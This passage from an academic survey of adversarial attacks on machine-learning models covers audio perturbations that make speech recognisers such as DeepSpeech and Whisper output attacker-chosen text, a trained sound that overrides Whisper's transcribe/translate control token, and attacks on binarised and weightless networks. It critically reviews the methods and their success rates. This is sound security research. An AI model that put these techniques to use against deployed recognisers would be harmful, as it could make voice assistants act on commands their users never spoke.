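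The argument applies to the attack by Schönherr and colleagues, which backpropagates through Kaldi's own preprocessing and scales the gradient there. It applies poorly to the attack by Qin and colleagues, who calculate the perturbation's spectrum themselves and add a penalty to the loss wherever it rises above the threshold. This requires only the recording and the perturbation, both of which the attacker has. Protopopov later used masking against wav2vec 2.0, which takes the waveform as input, and produced the target sentence in some playbacks. A masking attack may therefore need rewriting for a recogniser of this kind, but it remains possible in principle.

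The 2021 paper offers one way to rewrite it. At each step, the attack takes the sign of the gradient at the waveform, as FGSM does, and applies a Fourier transform to the result. It then rescales the components that exceed the masking threshold:

$$\Delta' = |M|\,\frac{\Delta}{|\Delta|}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a complex number describing one frequency in one short window, and $M$ is the threshold for that frequency and window. If $\Delta$ is $3+4i$, its strength is 5. A threshold of 2 reduces it to $1.2+1.6i$, which has strength 2 and the same phase. A standard algorithm turns the rescaled spectrum back into an approximate waveform, which the attack adds to the recording.

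Abdullah and colleagues tested the attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings with 50 target sentences each. It always succeeded on DeepSpeech, but only 76% of the time on a version of Wav2Letter that reads the waveform. Carlini and Wagner's attack also fell short of 100% on Wav2Letter, so masking may not be the cause of the lower success rate. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that Wav2Letter is harder to attack because it has no recurrent layer or because it does not use MFCC features. That is doubtful, since in Olivier and Raj's comparison of seven recognisers, Carlini and Wagner's attack failed only on the recurrent models.

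In a listening test with 100 people, between 83% and 97% judged Carlini and Wagner's version of a recording noisier than the new version. The test didn't compare the new version with the original, so it doesn't show that the perturbation is inaudible. The published algorithm also applies the threshold to each step rather than to the total perturbation, which could be well above the threshold after up to 1,000 steps.

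### From CTC to Whisper

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech used the CTC loss, which needs a label for each audio frame. Attention-based recognisers such as Lingvo don't produce these labels, so Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo using the cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in the target transcription. Their attack succeeded every time.

The same replacement wasn't enough for Whisper. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the standard attack had trouble because the first token was particularly hard to change. They gave that token extra weight. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and the target has $n$ tokens, the new loss is

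$$\frac{1}{n+\lambda}\left[(1+\lambda)\,\ell_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n}\ell_i\right]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, which raises the first token's share of the weight in a ten-token target from 10% to about 18%. The first token probably matters so much because Whisper chooses each token based on the ones before it. If the first word is wrong, the attacker's later words may become unlikely.

The target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". On the four English-only Whisper models, the attack produced this exact transcription for 13 to 17 of 17 recordings. On the five multilingual models, it did so for 9 to 14 and mostly needed louder perturbations. It succeeded every time on a smaller Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make targeted attacks harder, but 17 recordings is a small sample. The success criterion is also unclear, because they say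 that only perturbations with an SNR above 30 dB counted, yet the average for the largest model is 26.6 dB. They don't report how often the attack succeeded without the extra weight, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Untargeted PGD worked on Whisper without such a fix. At an SNR of 35 dB, it raised the word error rate to between 45% on the largest model and 103% on the smallest multilingual one. Whisper's resistance to ordinary noise gave it little protection against PGD. With random noise as loud as the speech, the small multilingual Whisper had an error rate of 52%, compared with 89% for the LibriSpeech Transformer, but under PGD both had rates of about 75%.

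Whisper also has parts that a plain CTC recogniser lacks, and these give an attacker new options. Before transcribing, a multilingual Whisper model detects the language with a classifier that returns one label, so a targeted PGD attack designed for images works on it without changes. Thirty steps at 45 dB made the medium model mistake the language and pushed its error rate above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in its training data. The error rate rose less for common languages such as Italian. A single perturbation trained on 70 sentences raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points across all the languages tested.

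A special token tells Whisper whether to transcribe speech or translate it into English. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, trained a short sound that overrides this setting when an attacker plays it before the speech. For each training recording, they took the text that Whisper writes in translation mode and adjusted the sound to make that text as likely as possible in transcription mode. They tested the medium model on French speech it hadn't heard during the attack's training:

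| Sound | Length | Amplitude limit | Average probability that the output is English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0% |
| Weak | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| Medium | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% |

Almost every output was either wholly English or wholly French, which the averages do not show. The strong sound is not a small perturbation. Samples in a recording normally run from -1 to 1, so an amplitude limit of 2 does not constrain it. Strong sounds trained separately on German and on Russian speech also produced English output about 95% of the time, but the translations were clearly worse than those Whisper produces when asked to translate.

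This attack and the earlier one that silences Whisper both need a decoder controlled by special tokens, so neither has a direct equivalent for CTC recognisers. Universal attacks in general are less tied to one design. Raina and colleagues cite work from 2021 that extended targeted universal attacks to CTC and attention-based recognisers, and to transducers, which are common in live transcription.

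It is still unknown whether the live-speech attack by Xie and colleagues can be adapted to Whisper. They trained its generator only against CTC models and left adding an encoder-decoder model to the training for future work.

### Attacks built for easier speech tasks

The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues assumes that the model has a short list of possible outputs and that its scores can be used to track the search's progress. When Olivier and Raj ran it on seven full speech recognisers, they had to stop aiming for a chosen transcription and aim for any error instead, "to keep some amount of attack success". Even then, 2,000 iterations at an SNR of 20 dB raised the word error rate by only about 7 to 20 percentage points. The rate rose from 2.9% to 11.1% for the large wav2vec 2.0 and from 5.0% to 25.5% for the recurrent attention-based model.

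The Kenansville attack, which removes the weakest components of a sound, did worse, with no significant effect on any of the seven unless the distortion was loud enough for a person to notice easily. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues had described signal-processing attacks like this one as less dependent on the model than gradient attacks, but they may depend more on the recording. Olivier and Raj point out that the original examples came from lower-quality audio than LibriSpeech, and suggest that the attack works best on speech the recogniser already finds difficult.

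### Integer programming on ReLU networks

Researchers wrote integer programs for attacking full-precision networks before Khalil and colleagues wrote theirs for BNNs. The full-precision programs cover networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If $a$ is the sum, $y$ the output, and $L$ and $U$ are limits on the sum with $L$ below zero and $U$ above it, four inequalities describe the neuron:

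$$y \ge a, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le a - L(1-h), \qquad y \le U h$$

Setting the switch $h$ to 1 forces $y$ to equal $a$, and setting it to 0 forces $y$ to be zero. As in a BNN, the solver makes one yes-or-no choice per neuron, and the big-M constraints are loose for both kinds of network. Khalil and colleagues note that earlier work observed this looseness on ReLU networks.

The ReLU networks were small. In 2018, Khalil and colleagues described their networks, which had 200 to 1,000 hidden neurons, as larger than most in recent papers that used integer programming or SAT solvers, including two papers on ReLU networks. They did not give the sizes of the other networks. Exact verifiers have since handled convolutional full-precision networks, including those Jia and Rinard used for comparison.

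IProp would be harder to reuse on a ReLU network. It starts by choosing an ideal output for every neuron in the last hidden layer, which is possible because each output is either +1 or -1. A ReLU's output has no fixed maximum, so if a neuron favours the attacker's class, a higher output is always better and there is no definite target to pass back to earlier layers. IProp is also less necessary there, because ReLU networks usually have gradients that FGSM and PGD can use.

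### Networks without weights

Gradient attacks require a network with weights, or at least sums, that a gradient can pass through, and weightless neural networks have neither. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* studies a family of these networks based on a model called WiSARD. WiSARD turns each pixel into a few bits and divides the bits into groups. For every class, it keeps one table per group listing the bit patterns that appeared in training images of that class. To classify a new image, it looks up each group's pattern in the matching table for every class, gives the class one vote for each pattern found, and picks the class with the most votes.

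The straight-through estimator can replace the gradient of a sign function, but a table lookup has no sum to pass a gradient back to. The study therefore starts with the conversion of pixels into bits, the only place where small changes can enter. With four bits per pixel, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a brightness of 0.7 becomes 1110. A change of up to 0.11 can move that brightness across either the 0.6 or the 0.8 threshold.

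Adding up the thresholds that an attacker can make each pixel cross gives an upper limit on the number of bits the attacker can flip. The true number may be lower because a pixel can't move up and down at once. If the flippable bits belong to $q$ groups, the winning class can lose at most $q$ votes and a rival can gain at most $q$, so the prediction can't change if the lead is greater than $2q$. For example, a class that leads by 9 votes is safe if four groups can change, but not necessarily if five can. The proof covers standard WiSARD, but not the variants that replace its tables with compressed, approximate memories.

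The study attacked WiSARD on MNIST in two ways. The first, simulated annealing, picks a pixel at random and moves its value just past a neighbouring threshold. It keeps changes that reduce the correct class's lead, and early in the search it also keeps some that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The attacker has to know the thresholds as well as the class scores, although the study calls this a black-box attack. The second method runs gradient attacks on a surrogate trained to imitate WiSARD, so it relies on the adversarial examples transferring from the surrogate to WiSARD.

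| Bits per pixel | Simulated annealing | Basic iterative method, via surrogate | FGSM with momentum, via surrogate | Pixels whose code the surrogate attack can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 8.69% | 7.43% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 13.57% | 15.00% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 30.99% | 25.45% | 10.3% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 35.66% | 39.68% | 100% |

The surrogate columns give the share of examples that fooled WiSARD after fooling the surrogate. Finer encoding made the model much easier to attack but barely changed its normal accuracy, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0%.

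The methods had different perturbation budgets, which partly explains the gap between them. The surrogate attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.15. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, and with one bit the only threshold is at 0.5, so these attacks could not move a black pixel across it. Simulated annealing limited the sum of squared changes to 9. Raising a black pixel to 0.5 uses 0.25 of that total, so the attack could do this for about 36 pixels. With six bits the first threshold is at 1/7, and the same limit allows about 440 black pixels to reach it.

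Counting thresholds explains why success rises with the number of bits, but not how much it rises. Going from two bits to four increased the share of pixels within the surrogate attack's reach only from 6.1% to 10.3%, yet the basic iterative method's success rose by 17 points. Going from four bits to six brought all of them within reach, but success rose by less than 5 points.

The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. A variant called BTHOWeN places them close together around each pixel's average brightness. Random noise alone, at 0.1 per pixel, cut its accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds and everything else unchanged, its accuracy under the same noise was 94.33%.

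The study also tested attacks on another task, detecting malicious network traffic. FGSM using a surrogate model lowered standard WiSARD's accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, but random noise with the same limit per feature lowered it by 24, so the gradient accounted for only part of the drop. The altered data also didn't have to correspond to traffic that anyone could send. On one dataset, accuracy was still 84% under attack, but the model classified 85% of malicious samples as normal, including any it would have missed without the attack.

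### Binarised keyword spotters

Developers also binarise networks that detect a few spoken keywords on small devices, so attacks on BNNs and attacks on speech recognisers are both relevant to these networks. A brief search found no published attack on such a system, but it could easily have missed one.

Existing results suggest what an attack on a binary keyword spotter would involve, though none of what follows has been tested. A keyword spotter chooses from a short list of words, so the attacker doesn't have to produce a whole sentence. The main obstacle would probably be the masked gradients of a fully binary network, which rescaled logits and a straight-through estimator might overcome. Exact search would be harder to adapt if the device computes features such as MFCCs. The Fourier transform is linear, but taking the strength of each frequency and then its logarithm isn't, so these steps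 don't fit into a linear program. A solver could still prove that no small change to the features alters the keyword, but an attacker changes the waveform, so someone would also have to work out how far a change to the waveform can move the features.

### What a method gains from structure

Methods designed around one structure can do things that general ones can't. Solving an integer program can prove that an attack is the best possible, and a sound of less than a second can stop Whisper from transcribing speech because one token ends the transcript. How hard it is to adapt such a method depends on how much of it relies on the structure. Replacing the CTC loss left the rest of Carlini and Wagner's procedure intact, and attacking Whisper then required only a heavier weight on one token. But IProp's whole search depends on two-valued neurons, and the annealing attack on WiSARD would have no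 thresholds to target in an ordinary network.

However, a method designed for one architecture may not depend on it. Gupta and Ajanthan devised their rescaling of the logits for BNNs, but it also strengthened attacks on full-precision networks. On a full-precision ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 21.64%, and the rescaled version reduced it to 5.70%. The gain on a VGG-16 was little more than one percentage point, and PGD without rescaling already reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero. Rescaling corrects for overconfident outputs, which full-precision networks can also have.
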